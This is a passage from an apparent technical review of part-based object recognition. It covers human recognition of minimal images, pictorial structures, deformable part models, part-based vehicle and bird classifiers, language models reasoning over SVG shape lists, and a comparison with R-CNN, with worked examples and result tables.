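Benoni and colleagues suggested that the delay arose because viewers repeatedly compared the inside of the picture with a stored model of the object. They thought three other explanations were less likely. Eye movements take time, but the images were small and in the centre of view. Gathering evidence about a noisy or changing display also takes time, but these pictures did not change. Filling in hidden parts of an object is slow too, but nothing hid any part of these images, and the delays were longer than in studies of hidden objects.

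Recognition reached 45% after 200 milliseconds of viewing when no scrambled picture followed, the same rate as after half a second when one did. This suggests that people need time to process the picture more than time to look at it. The result fits the account of Ben-Yosef and colleagues, but it doesn't show what the brain does in that time. Any process that goes over the image repeatedly would be slow, whether or not it tests for parallel lines.

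Recordings from inside the brain give more direct evidence. *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain* (Casile, Cordier and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 12 people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In the six patients with enough electrodes in the right places, the researchers estimated the influence of one brain area on another by how well activity in the first predicted later activity in the second. When patients viewed minimal images, the frontal lobe's influence on the temporal lobe, which is closely involved in recognising objects, was stronger at first, typically from about 96 milliseconds. The temporal lobe's influence on the frontal lobe became stronger at about 312 milliseconds. When patients viewed reduced images that they did not recognise, the researchers found only influence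 from the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe.

If the frontal lobe sent back a guess about the category, one would expect an early signal from it. However, the method measures statistical dependence, so the signal could carry something less specific, such as attention. Electrodes in either lobe typically began to distinguish recognisable from unrecognisable images only after 300 milliseconds, well after the early signal began.

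Casile and colleagues also showed the same reduced images again after the patients had seen the minimal images and the complete objects. The patients now recognised most of them. Knowing what to look for clearly helps, as the top-down account implies. The finding also limits what one can infer from comparing minimal and reduced images. A person who knows that a reduced image shows a horse can apparently recognise it without a connection at the muzzle, or remembers the picture.

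### Learning relations without naming them

A network might learn the relations itself. Training could in principle produce a deep filter that responds to parallel lines, or to two outlines meeting at a mouth, if that helped to separate horses from other things. Nobody would have to list the relations or write 14 procedures, and the network could use relations that have no name.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues trained a segmentation network to find the same parts. Its accuracy was closer to that of their model with only the basic set of relations than to that of the full model. But they considered it plausible that networks with memory and feedback would do better, and suggested learning from true examples and negatives instead of searching through a fixed list. The project's later code release, *full interpretation*, includes networks trained directly on the hand-marked parts, some with a top-down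 stage.

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like scene interpretation by a guided counterstream processing*, showed that a network can learn to extract relations when it is instructed which one to extract. Their network processes an image, sends an instruction such as "right of" plus the name of an object back down through its layers, and then processes the image again. In one test, each picture contained 24 handwritten characters, and the network had to name the left or right neighbour of a given character. It did well on pairs of neighbours that the researchers had kept out of the training pictures. A nearly identical network received the instruction only at its last layer, so it had to extract all the neighbours at once. It had little or no success with the new pairs when pictures contained 24 characters, and partial success when they contained only six.

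A hand-written procedure for each relation is therefore unnecessary, at least for simple relations in artificial pictures. The experiment does support the other half of the two-stage proposal, that selecting what to compute makes relations easier to learn. But the instruction need not come from the top. When Ullman and colleagues supplied it together with the image, the network handled new pairs about as well but needed substantially more training examples.

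Ordinary classification networks receive no such instruction, and it is less clear how much they learn about arrangement. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) cites earlier findings that vision transformers, networks that compare all the patches of an image with one another, attend more to texture than to shape and fail to capture how the parts of a shape are arranged. It adds that they might not need to, since a pair of ears can be enough to identify a rabbit. The same paper reports that transformers represent whole shapes better after training that directs their attention within each object, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the training. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compared 86 pretrained models and found that they also differ in how they process whole shapes.

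Even a network that learned every relation in the table would be harder to read than the interpretation model. In Ullman and colleagues' network, a person can read the instruction ("right of" and a character) and the answer, but the calculation between them depends on learned weights, so a wrong answer can't be traced to an explicit threshold such as 0.2.

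## Searching for the best arrangement of parts

After testing the relations, a program has to combine the results into a score for each arrangement of parts and find the arrangement with the best score. A simple score allows a fast search that is guaranteed to find the best arrangement, but a score that uses many relations at once usually doesn't.

### Springs and exact search

Pictorial structures, the face models with springs between their pieces, have one of the simplest scores. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2005), in *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition*, write it as a cost, so lower is better:

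cost(L) = Σ mᵢ(lᵢ) + Σ dᵢⱼ(lᵢ, lⱼ)

The arrangement L gives each part i a location lᵢ. The first sum runs over the parts, and mᵢ(lᵢ) measures how badly the picture at that location matches part i. The second sum runs over the pairs of parts that a spring connects, and dᵢⱼ measures how far the spring stretches.

Suppose a model has only a nose and a mouth, connected by a spring, and the mouth should be two rows of pixels below the nose. The spring's penalty is the square of the number of rows by which the mouth misses that position. The program adds this to a penalty for how badly the picture matches a mouth, and chooses the row with the lowest total. If the nose is in row 3, the ideal row for the mouth is 5, but the picture there matches badly, so the total is 4 + 0 = 4. Row 6 matches better and is one row off, so its total is 1 + 1 = 2. In row 8, a shadow under the lip matches perfectly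 but is three rows off, so its total is 0 + 9 = 9. The program chooses row 6, although a search for the mouth alone would have chosen the shadow.

With h possible locations for each of n parts, there are hⁿ arrangements to compare. For arbitrary costs and connections the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher made it manageable by requiring the springs to form a tree, in which no chain of springs leads back to its starting point. Many objects fit this requirement. In a human body, for example, the torso connects to the head, upper arms and upper legs, and each upper arm or leg connects to the lower one.

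The search begins at the ends of the tree. For every possible location of the upper arm, the program finds the best location for the lower arm and stores it with its cost. No other part has a spring to the lower arm, so the program never needs to reconsider this choice. It then treats the stored costs as part of the cost of the upper arm and repeats the calculation for every possible location of the torso:

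Bⱼ(lᵢ) = min [ mⱼ(lⱼ) + dᵢⱼ(lᵢ, lⱼ) + Σ B_c(lⱼ) ]

Here j is the current part, i is its neighbour toward the torso, and c stands for any parts attached further out. The minimum runs over all locations lⱼ. At the torso, the program picks the location with the lowest total and reads off the stored location of every other part. This method would not work with a spring between the two hands, because the best location for one hand would then depend on the location of the other.

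The search now takes about n × h² steps, which is still too many. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's body model has ten parts, and each can take 70 × 70 positions, 10 lengths and 32 angles, or over 1.5 million locations. A single spring would require more than two trillion comparisons. They added a second restriction, that the penalty for stretching a spring must grow with the square of the stretch. The program can then calculate B with a generalised version of the distance map that the interpretation model uses to test for parallel contours. This map gives each pixel the lowest available sum of distance and mismatch, rather than the distance to the nearest marked pixel. A known algorithm fills it in, in a time proportional to the number of locations. The complete search takes hardly longer than matching each part separately without the springs.

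The program learned the springs from examples in which people had labelled the parts. It gave two parts a stiff spring if their relative position varied little. It also chose which parts to connect by finding the tree whose connected pairs had the most predictable relative positions. For the body, this tree matched human anatomy.

A face model with five parts (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) needed 20 labelled photographs for training and searched a new picture in under a second. It found a good arrangement when up to two parts were hidden, because the springs held the hidden parts in sensible places, but it failed when three were hidden.

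With the body model, the arrangement with the best score could still be wrong, and a better search would not have helped because the fault was in the score. The model worked on silhouettes and counted the pixels under each part separately, so it could place both legs on the same leg in the picture and count those pixels twice. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher therefore sampled 200 arrangements at random, with likelier ones drawn more often, and picked the one whose shape was closest to the silhouette by chamfer distance. This took about a minute per picture.

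### Parts without names

The deformable part model of 2010 arranges its springs as a star. Every part connects to the root, a coarse template of the whole object, and to nothing else. Its score is higher for better arrangements:

score = Σ Fᵢ · φ(pᵢ) − Σ dᵢ · (dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dxᵢ², dyᵢ²) + b

Each filter Fᵢ is a grid of learned weights, and φ(pᵢ) gives the direction and strength of the picture's edges at position pᵢ. The first sum includes the root as well as the parts, whose filters are applied to the picture at twice the root's resolution. In the second sum, dxᵢ and dyᵢ measure how far part i is from its usual place relative to the root, and the four numbers in dᵢ set the penalty for that displacement. The constant b makes scores comparable when a category has several models, such as one for bicycles seen from the side and another for those seen from the front.

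Training starts with dᵢ = (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) for every part. With these values, moving a part three steps sideways and one step down lowers the score by 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, so the program does it only if the filter's response improves by more than 1. Training then adjusts the four numbers, so a part may end up moving more freely sideways than up and down.

Once the root's location is fixed, the program can choose the best place for each part independently. With the same kind of distance map as before, Felzenszwalb and colleagues could search a photograph in about two seconds on a desktop computer.

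The training pictures have a box around each object but no marked parts. Felzenszwalb and colleagues wrote in 2013 that marking parts takes time and that the choice can be ambiguous, and asked what the right parts of a sofa would be. In 2010, they had also argued that people might choose parts that are not the best for detection. Their program first trains the root filter, then places a fixed number of rectangular parts (six in 2010, eight in 2013) over the areas where this filter has its strongest positive weights. It then alternates between finding the best placement of the parts in each training object and retraining the filters on those placements.

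In one illustration, Felzenszwalb and colleagues label two of the filters for a person "head" and "right shoulder". These names describe what the filters happened to match. Training doesn't require a filter to correspond to a body part, so another might cover half a sleeve and some of the background.

### Scoring an arrangement by vote

The interpretation model combines up to 14 kinds of relation among named parts. Some, such as containment, are true or false, and others, such as straightness, are numbers. For each arrangement, the program lists the results in a fixed order. The third entry might be 1 because the eye lies inside the right region, and the fourth might be 0.9 because an outline is nearly straight.

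Ben-Yosef and colleagues pass this list to a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each decision tree asks a series of questions about the entries, for instance whether the straightness is above 0.8, and the answer to one question determines the next. It ends with a vote of 1 if the arrangement looks like a correct horse's head and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average vote:

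g(I, π) = (1/K) · Σ tₖ(φ(I, π))

I is the image, π is the arrangement, φ(I, π) is the list of results, tₖ is the vote of tree k, and K is the number of trees. If 170 out of 200 trees vote for an arrangement, its score is 0.85.

A standard training procedure chooses questions that separate correct arrangements in the annotated pictures from arrangements found in other pictures. It trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples, so the trees tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their votes cancels some of those mistakes.

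A forest can represent combinations that springs can't, because the penalty for stretching one spring is the same however far the others are stretched. In a decision tree, a curved edge of a tie can count against the arrangement when the other edge is straight, but in its favour when both edges curve together. Ben-Yosef and colleagues also point out that different trees can accept different versions of an object, which helps when its parts vary.

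The fast exact search no longer works with the forest's score. It requires a score that splits into separate terms for single parts and connected pairs, and the forest's average doesn't. The relations don't form a tree of connections either, since relative location alone links all 28 pairs among eight parts, and bridging can involve three parts at once. The score is also harder to explain than a sum of spring terms, because a reader would have to consult every tree in the forest to see where 0.85 came from.

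### Changing one part at a time

Eight parts with ten candidates each allow 10⁸, or 100 million, arrangements. At 10,000 scores a second, a program would need nearly three hours to score them all for one tiny picture. Ben-Yosef and colleagues used coordinate descent instead, a method that improves one choice at a time:

1. Choose a candidate at random for every part.
2. Try all ten candidates for the first part while the other seven parts stay where they are, and keep the one with the highest score.
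3. Do the same for each of the other parts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.

One sweep through the parts scores 8 × 10 = 80 arrangements. The researchers found that three random starts were usually enough. If each start needed five sweeps, the program would score 1,200 arrangements in total, or about one in every 83,000 possible arrangements.

The score never falls from one step to the next, so the search always ends. However, it guarantees only a local optimum, an arrangement that no change to a single part can improve. Suppose the program has placed both the eye and the ear on the background, where a dark spot and a textured patch happen to have the right relation to each other. This arrangement scores 0.6. Moving only the eye to its true place lowers the score to 0.4, and moving only the ear lowers it to 0.5. Moving both would raise it to 0.9, but the program moves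 one part at a time, so it stops at 0.6. A different random start may avoid this result, and using three starts makes that more likely. Ben-Yosef and colleagues say three were enough because there are few parts.

If the search gets stuck, the program may also fail to recognize a real horse, because it rejects pictures whose best score is low.

The interpretation model also differs from pictorial structures in using shortlists. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's program doesn't rule out any location for any part until it has taken the springs into account, so it can find a lower leg that would be unrecognisable on its own. The interpretation model can't find such a part if its shortlist of ten has left it out.

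### How accurately the model places the parts

To measure accuracy, Ben-Yosef and colleagues compared the model's parts with parts a person had marked. For each pair of regions, they divided the shared area by the total area covered, so a perfect match scores 1. For example, two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so they score 0.67. To compare points and contours, the researchers drew a small square around each point, with a size of 12% of the picture, and widened each contour into a strip, with a width of 4% of the picture.

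The measure is strict for such small pictures. The horse-head pictures in the project's code release, *full interpretation*, are 30 pixels wide, and an eye placed one pixel too far to the left scores only about 0.57.

For each of four objects, the researchers trained the model on 120 annotated examples and 25,000 pictures of other things. They trained one version with only the basic relations (location and visual appearance) and one with all 14. A second person marked the parts in at least 50 pictures of each object, which shows how closely two people agree.

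| Object | Test pictures | Basic relations | All 14 relations | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 480 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Man in a suit | 330 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Eye | 120 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Bicycle | 120 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The added relations improved the result for all four objects. On average, they closed a little under half of the gap between the basic version and the second person. Both versions used the same kind of score and the same search, so the improvement is good evidence that the relations themselves help to locate parts.

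The gain was largest for the horse's head, where the basic version had trouble with several parts. The score for the ear rose from 0.11 to 0.37, for the lower outline of the neck from 0.32 to 0.63, and for the mane from 0.34 to 0.61. Parts with a distinctive appearance had less room to improve. The tie knot went from 0.62 to 0.66, and the region of the bicycle's fork from 0.72 to 0.73. Of the 33 parts in the four models, only the white of the eye got worse, falling from 0.56 to 0.54.

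The full model still did worse than the second person on all 33 parts. It came closest on the shoulder line of the man in a suit (0.63 against 0.66) and was furthest behind on the lower edge of the bicycle's top tube (0.43 against 0.84). People agree well on where that edge is, so the gap probably isn't due to a vague definition of the part. The model may have picked one of the bicycle's other straight tubes, which run in similar directions.

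Tests of the earlier version of the model showed that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Ben-Yosef and colleagues trained it on 120 images of horses' heads and tested it on 620 others. With its full set of relations at the time, it placed 1.45 times as many parts correctly as with a reduced set. They also picked ten test images at random from those to which both versions gave a high score. Of the 80 parts in these images, the full version misplaced 6 and the reduced version misplaced 29, more than a third.

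The researchers compared their model with a segmentation network of a type introduced in 2015, whose results were closer to the basic version's than to the full model's. In their shorter paper, Ben-Yosef and colleagues noted that such networks produce coarse regions because they shrink their maps along the way. This is a serious handicap when a part is a thin curve or a single point. The newer networks in the code release use U-Net, a design that passes fine detail from the early layers directly to the later ones, but the release reports no results for them. The comparison therefore shows that the relations helped against one early network, but it is little guide to how a current network would do on these pictures.

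### From small patches to whole objects

All these results come from one kind of small patch for each of four objects. The hand-cut patches showed each object at about the same position and scale. The table therefore measures how well the model places parts once it has the right category and a well-framed patch. The model of a horse's head can't interpret a hoof or a tail. For those, someone would have to list the parts, annotate more pictures and train another model.

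Extra edges in a patch do no harm in themselves, because the program searches for the parts in its model and can leave other edges unassigned. A missing part is a bigger problem, because the program matches every part in the model to something in the image, even if a part such as an ear is hidden behind a post. Ben-Yosef and colleagues accept this limit for a single patch, arguing that an object normally contains several minimal images and only one needs to remain fully visible.

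Searching for whole objects would take much more computation. With 30 parts and ten candidates each, there would be 10³⁰ arrangements. A sweep of coordinate descent would still score only 300 of them, but each score would take more work, because the program has to recheck every relation that involves the part it changed. Each part belongs to 21 groups of three in a model with 8 parts and to 406 in a model with 30. If a relation applied to every group of three, the number of checks in a sweep would rise from 80 × 21 = 1,680 to 300 × 406 = 121,800. The real numbers would be lower, because training keeps only the useful relations. A larger model would probably also have more local optima, so three random starts might no longer be enough.

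Ben-Yosef and colleagues proposed to avoid one large search by interpreting small patches separately, combining patches that belong to the same object, and then working outwards into the surroundings. They illustrated the last step with a picture of someone feeding a horse. Only 20% of viewers recognised the hand when they saw it alone, but 91% recognised it in a patch that also showed the horse's head. A program could similarly look for a hand near the horse's mouth once it had found the mouth. This would keep each search small, but if the program misplaced the mouth, it would also look for the hand in the wrong place.

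## Deep part detectors followed by a simple decision rule

The interpretation model has to search for its parts because edges and dark spots have no reliable names. Current part-based systems usually use a deep network to find the parts. An object detector, trained on many labelled parts, processes a photograph once and returns a list of parts, each with a name, a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. A small rule that a person can read, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum, then turns the list into a category.

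*Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness* (Caduff, Zahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for roadside traffic cameras. It sorts vehicles into 19 categories, including bikes, buses and trucks that differ only in what they carry. It detects 16 parts, including the fronts of cars, vans, buses and trucks, loads shaped like a box, a tank or a trough, several kinds of roof, and wheels. Before training the detector, the researchers used a decision tree to check that these parts were enough, in principle, to tell all 19 categories apart.

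To label the parts in their 4,779 images, the researchers trained a rough detector on ten hand-marked images per part, ran it on more images, corrected its mistakes and trained a better detector on the corrected labels. This saved 50% to 80% of the manual work, depending on the part, and produced 21,061 marked parts, including 12,765 wheels.

The final detector is a small version of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. For every kind of part, at least 97% of the detections are correct, and the detector finds at least 96.5% of the parts present. The setting makes detection easier because the pictures show the vehicles from the side, and the program stretches each picture so that this side lies flat and has a standard scale.

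### From a tree to 69 part scores

In an earlier version, the decision rule was a tree that tested whether certain parts were present and checked properties computed from them, such as how many wheels stood on the road. Two of these tests used named measurements but were still hard to interpret, because nobody could state the classifier's boundary as a short rule. One decided whether a long vehicle was articulated by passing three measurements, such as the ratio of the gaps between successive wheels, to a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The other used a similar classifier to pick out trucks driving without a trailer.

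The tree also treats every part as either present or absent, so one false detection can send a vehicle down the wrong branch. The newer version keeps the detector and replaces the tree. It first gives each detected part a location score, which measures how close the part is to a place where it usually sits on a given kind of vehicle:

L = max exp[ −½ (x − mⱼ)ᵀ (4Cⱼ)⁻¹ (x − mⱼ) ]

Here x is the position of the detected part, mⱼ is one of its usual places, and the matrix Cⱼ describes how much the position varies around that place in the training images. The maximum runs over all the usual places, so each wheel gets the score for the place it fits best. For a part that is d standard deviations from its place, the formula reduces to exp(−d²/8). A wheel exactly in place scores 1, a wheel one standard deviation away scores about 0.88, and a wheel four standard deviations away scores 0.14. Without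 the 4 in front of Cⱼ, the last score would be 0.0003. Caduff and colleagues added this factor because the next stage trained better when the scores of displaced parts were not so close to zero.

The program then combines all the detections of one kind of part into a part score:

P = (1/n) · Σ sᵢLᵢ

The number n is how many such parts the vehicle should have, and sᵢ is the detector's confidence in detection i. Suppose a truck should have five wheels and the detector finds four, each with a confidence of 0.9 and one standard deviation out of place. The part score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.88 / 5, or about 0.64. With the fifth wheel it would be 0.79. A missing wheel therefore lowers the score a little, whereas in a tree that counts wheels it could send the vehicle down a different branch.

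There are 69 part scores, one for each pairing of a part with a category in which it can occur. The same wheel counts towards the wheel score for cars, the wheel score for vans and so on, with a different location score each time. For each category, the program multiplies the 69 scores by learned weights and adds the products. It then converts the 19 totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With only three categories, totals of 4, 2 and 1 would become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

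A person can check a decision by looking at the 69 products for the chosen category, which the researchers draw as red lines (for) and blue lines (against). Reading the whole rule is harder because it has 69 × 19 = 1,311 weights. As in Lipton's flu example, the sign of a single weight can mislead, because the wheel scores for two similar trucks tend to rise and fall together.

The rule uses far fewer kinds of relation than the interpretation model. It checks where each part lies but doesn't compare parts with each other. The formula also allows two detections to count towards the same wheel position. The rule is probably adequate for rigid vehicles in a straightened side view, but it would work less well for a swinging tie.

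### How well the vehicle classifier works

Caduff and colleagues split the images into five groups and tested the system on each group after training it on the other four. The linear rule classified 98.6% of the images correctly, the tree 98.5% and an ordinary convolutional network 98.3%. The linear rule and the network differ by about three images in each test group of 956, and the researchers treat all three methods as equally accurate. Results vary more for rare categories. For trucks without a trailer, which had only 23 images, the linear rule reached 79%, the tree 90% and the network 83%.

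The two readable rules differ much more when the detector makes mistakes. The detector normally reports a part only if its confidence is at least 0.5. The researchers simulated false detections by lowering this threshold, so that the detector reported more and more parts that weren't there.

| Detection threshold | Decision tree | Linear rule | Linear rule, all confidences raised to at least 0.5 |
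|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 92.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

The third column is an easy test for the linear rule. The formula multiplies by the confidence, so a false part with a confidence of 0.002 can hardly change a part score. The last column is a harder test because every false part has a fairly high confidence. Accuracy still falls by less than a percentage point, presumably because most false parts are in the wrong places. The experiment adds false parts but doesn't remove true ones, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a barrier hides half the wheels.

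The near tie with the convolutional network is weaker evidence than the robustness test. That network is small, with four convolutional layers and two others. The researchers trained it from scratch on the vehicle images, whereas they fine-tuned an existing detector to find the parts. The part-based system also learned from over 21,000 marked parts, while the network received only the category of each image. A larger, pretrained network might do better. One of the five authors works for SICK, a sensor manufacturer that may have a commercial interest in the result.

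The part-based system takes 25 milliseconds per image on the processor of an embedded computer, while the network takes 7. Both are fast enough for live traffic.

In return, the researchers could trace an error to its source. The system had classified an articulated dump truck as an ordinary articulated truck because the detector had labelled its tall trough as a box-shaped load. Most misclassifications began with a mislabelled part. The list of parts shows which part was wrong, but not why the detector mistook a trough for a box.

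Operators can also add a category without retraining the detector if the new vehicle consists of parts the detector already finds. The program then only has to learn where those parts usually are and fit new weights. Car transporters, a late addition, did not meet this condition because they needed two new parts, a roof and a support.

### Leaving hard images to a network

Large parts are enough to separate most vehicles, but 200 species of bird differ in finer ways, and a small tree may not separate them all. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026), a network first predicts 112 named properties of the bird, and a tree then tests at most eight of them on the way to a leaf, the end of a path. Some leaves assign a species, and the others send the image to an ordinary network that works from the pixels.

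To decide which leaves should pass their images to the network, the program counts errors and adds a fixed penalty for each image passed on. Suppose 100 training images reach a leaf. Labeling them all as the most common species there would get 20 wrong, and the network gets 10 wrong. With a penalty of 0.05 per image, the total for passing them on is 10 + 5 = 15, which is less than 20, so the leaf passes them on. With a penalty of 0.15, the total is 25, and the leaf keeps them. Raising the penalty makes more of the decisions readable but usually lowers accuracy.

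On a standard set of bird photographs, the tree could decide 57% of the images itself while the combined system matched an earlier design, which ran the predicted properties through a network with about 60,000 weights. The properties come from a neural network for every image. When the tree decides, the path through it fully explains the step from properties to species. For the other 43% of images, a reader can see only why the tree passed the image on.

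*Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a related design for scenes with several objects. A detector proposes the objects, a second module assigns readable concepts to each object and to the whole image, and a simple classifier, such as a linear one, uses these concepts to make the decision.

### Language models that read a list of shapes

A decision tree or a weighted sum answers only the question its designers trained it for. A language model can answer new questions about the same picture if it receives the parts as text. Researchers often use Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a text format that lists a drawing's shapes with their coordinates and colours.

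In *An Investigation on LLMs' Visual Understanding Ability Using SVG for Image-Text Bridging*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the SVG code for simple pictures of six coloured shapes and asked questions such as which shape was closest to the grey one. GPT-4 answered 89% correctly when told to reason step by step and 50% when told to be brief. A network designed to learn relations and trained on this task from pixels reached 75%. These pictures suited the method because the code already listed every shape and its position.

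Traced contours are harder to interpret. When Cai and colleagues converted handwritten digits into outlines, GPT-4 recognised only 20% of them without examples, while a smaller language model they trained on the outlines recognised 99.1%. The training digits were white on black. When the researchers changed the colours of both digit and background, the trained language model still recognised 92.9%, but an image network trained on the same digits fell from 99.5% to 32.6%. A contour has much the same coordinates whatever its colour, so the language model was less able to rely on colour.

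Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Descriptive Language Model for Vector Graphics Reasoning*, added a step that gives the contours names. Their system works on diagrams and other flat graphics:

1. A fixed algorithm traces the coloured areas of the picture as SVG paths.
2. The program adds the paths to a blank picture one at a time, roughly from largest to smallest, and skips any path that makes little difference.
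3. A language model, trained on 160,000 artificial examples, converts each path into one or more of nine kinds of primitive, such as a circle, a triangle or a line segment, with its position, size and colour.
4. A general model, such as GPT-4, reads the list and answers the question.

One entry in such a list is a circle with its centre at (252, 315) and a radius of 202. To compare two lines, the general model can calculate their lengths from the endpoints. A line from (20, 50) to (20, 130) is 80 pixels long and one from (60, 90) to (156, 90) is 96, so they aren't equal. The list can also help with shapes that have no entry. In one maze, the converter described a star as two triangles, and GPT-4 identified them as the star marking the exit.

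The tests covered nine tasks with 100 questions each. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of them.

| Task | GPT-4o, image only | GPT-4, list only | GPT-4o, image and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute or obtuse angle | 63% | 89% | 90% |
| Equal or unequal lines | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Positions of two objects | 97% | 78% | 91% |
| Superlatives | 92% | 80% | 82% |
| Small maze (2 × 2) | 46% | 40% | 61% |
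| Larger maze (3 × 3) | 8% | 19% | 34% |
| Average of all nine | 66% | 66% | 77% |

The list helped most with angles and lengths, which follow directly from coordinates. It made GPT-4o worse at two tasks for which the image alone had been nearly enough. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to mistakes in the list. The pictures for these tasks contain semicircles, which aren't among the nine primitives, and the converter tended to label them as ellipses.

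The second step of the conversion also sometimes dropped very small objects along with the specks it was meant to remove. The converter tended to lose precise relations too, such as a line that cuts a circle exactly in half, because the artificial training examples had placed overlapping shapes at random. Such a relation depends on several coordinates together, so small errors in each can destroy it even when every shape is named correctly.

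Because the list is readable, the researchers could separate mistakes in the list from faulty reasoning. They examined ten wrong answers per task and redrew each picture from its list. They attributed an error to the list if a person couldn't answer the question from the redrawn picture, and otherwise to the model that had read the list. The list was the main cause of errors except in tasks with many steps, such as mazes. The reasoning errors included failing to notice that some four-sided shapes were rhombuses, although the list gave their corners.

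A model can answer a question about a picture correctly even when it has misread the picture. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, paired reasoning questions about 150 puzzle diagrams with simpler questions about what the diagrams showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an error about the picture in 29% of the puzzles it solved.

### Describing photographs as shapes

Photographs lose more than diagrams do when they are traced, because shapes and flat colours leave out texture. Cai and colleagues traced photographs from ten categories and had a language model classify the tracings. It got 68% right, compared with 91% for a standard image network given the original photographs. They gave a dog's fur as an example of the lost texture.

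*VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when an image is turned into SVG code. One model wrote code for each image, and a second model answered questions about the image, 464 in all, while seeing only the drawing that the code produced. The second model scored 61.7% with the original images and 46.8% with drawings by GPT-5, the best of the unaided models. People also did worse with drawings, scoring 40.6% instead of 50.4%, so some of the information was missing from the drawings and could not have been recovered by reading them better. Scores fell especially far on questions that required knowledge. For instance, a sketch of a historical figure may not show who it is.

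Lin and colleagues improved Claude 4 Opus's drawings by giving it better parts (the output of an object detector, contours from a segmentation network and any writing in the image) and letting it compare its drawing with the original and revise it. The score rose from 41.7% to 54.0%. In a separate test on everyday images, providing the names and positions of objects raised the score for questions about spatial arrangement from 49.5% to 54.9%, and adding the contours raised it to 63.1%. This is fairly direct evidence that contours carry information about arrangement that names and boxes don't.

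Parts can also be solid shapes instead of flat ones. In *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild a scene in code from cubes, spheres and cylinders, much as Biederman imagined people doing, before answering questions about it. On artificial scenes made of these shapes, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 45.5% to 51.9%. Reasoning in ordinary words raised it slightly more, to 52.8%. On real photographs, the method raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by about five percentage points but lowered the score of a small model that was weak at writing code by more than eleven. Results on cluttered rooms were mixed, probably because a few simple solids describe such rooms badly.

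Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *ChitraMiti*, tested whether a model given both a diagram and a written description can use one to correct the other. They gave geometry problems in Bengali to five fairly small or older models. The models did about as well with the description alone as with the description and the diagram together. Gemma 4, for example, scored 34.0% in both cases and 28.7% with the diagram alone. Its score fell to 29.6% when the researchers removed the numbers from the description and to 26.5% when they removed the spatial relations. The other four models' scores also fell more without the relations than without the numbers.

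Reza and colleagues then changed one relation in the description so that it contradicted the diagram, and gave the models both. The accuracy of all five fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. The models often followed the text even though the diagram showed the correct relation. In a system that works this way, a mistake in the list of parts can lead to a wrong answer even when the model also has the original picture.

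## Accuracy compared with deep convolutional networks

Part-based models lost their lead in object detection within a few years. In the PASCAL VOC challenge, a program has to draw a box around every object of 20 kinds, such as cats, buses and chairs. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The score is average precision, averaged over the 20 kinds. The deformable part model scored 33.4% on the 2010 test images. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, a convolutional system that scored 53.7% on the same images.

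R-CNN scores whole regions of a photograph without modelling an object's parts. An older procedure first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. The program stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels, and a network turns it into 4,096 numbers. For each kind of object, a linear classifier converts these numbers into a score, and a last step adjusts the region's borders. The researchers first trained the network on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned it on PASCAL's much smaller set. The deformable part model did not have this extra data, so the difference in accuracy partly reflects the difference in training data.

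The gap varied a lot between objects. These are scores on the 2007 test images:

| Object | Deformable part model | R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12.7% | 61.2% |
| Bird | 10.2% | 56.8% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 67.6% |
| Bicycle | 60.3% | 72.8% |
| Horse | 58.1% | 69.1% |
| Bottle | 27.3% | 36.8% |
| Average of all 20 | 33.7% | 58.5% |

The part model came closest to R-CNN on bottles, horses, buses and bicycles, and was furthest behind on dogs, birds and cats. One likely reason is that a bicycle keeps its shape and a horse is usually standing, whereas a cat can curl up in ways that a template with springs can't match. With a deeper, 16-layer network, R-CNN's average rose to 66.0%.

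The two systems also made different mistakes. A larger share of R-CNN's false detections were slightly misplaced boxes around the right object. The part model more often labeled background or another kind of object as the target.

### A part model written as a network

It would be natural to conclude that parts were the problem. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by rebuilding the part model as a network and changing one thing at a time. Each step of its search has an equivalent layer:

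1. Slide the filter for the whole object and the filter for each part over the picture. An ordinary convolutional layer does this.
2. For every position p, find the best place for the part nearby, taking the cost of moving it into account: D(p) = max [f(q) − d(p − q)]. Here f(q) is the filter's response at position q, and d is the penalty for the displacement.
3. Shift each part's map by the part's usual distance from the root, and add up the maps. A convolution can do this too, with a filter that has a single 1 for each map and 0s everywhere else.
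4. If the category has several models, such as a side view and a front view, keep the highest score.

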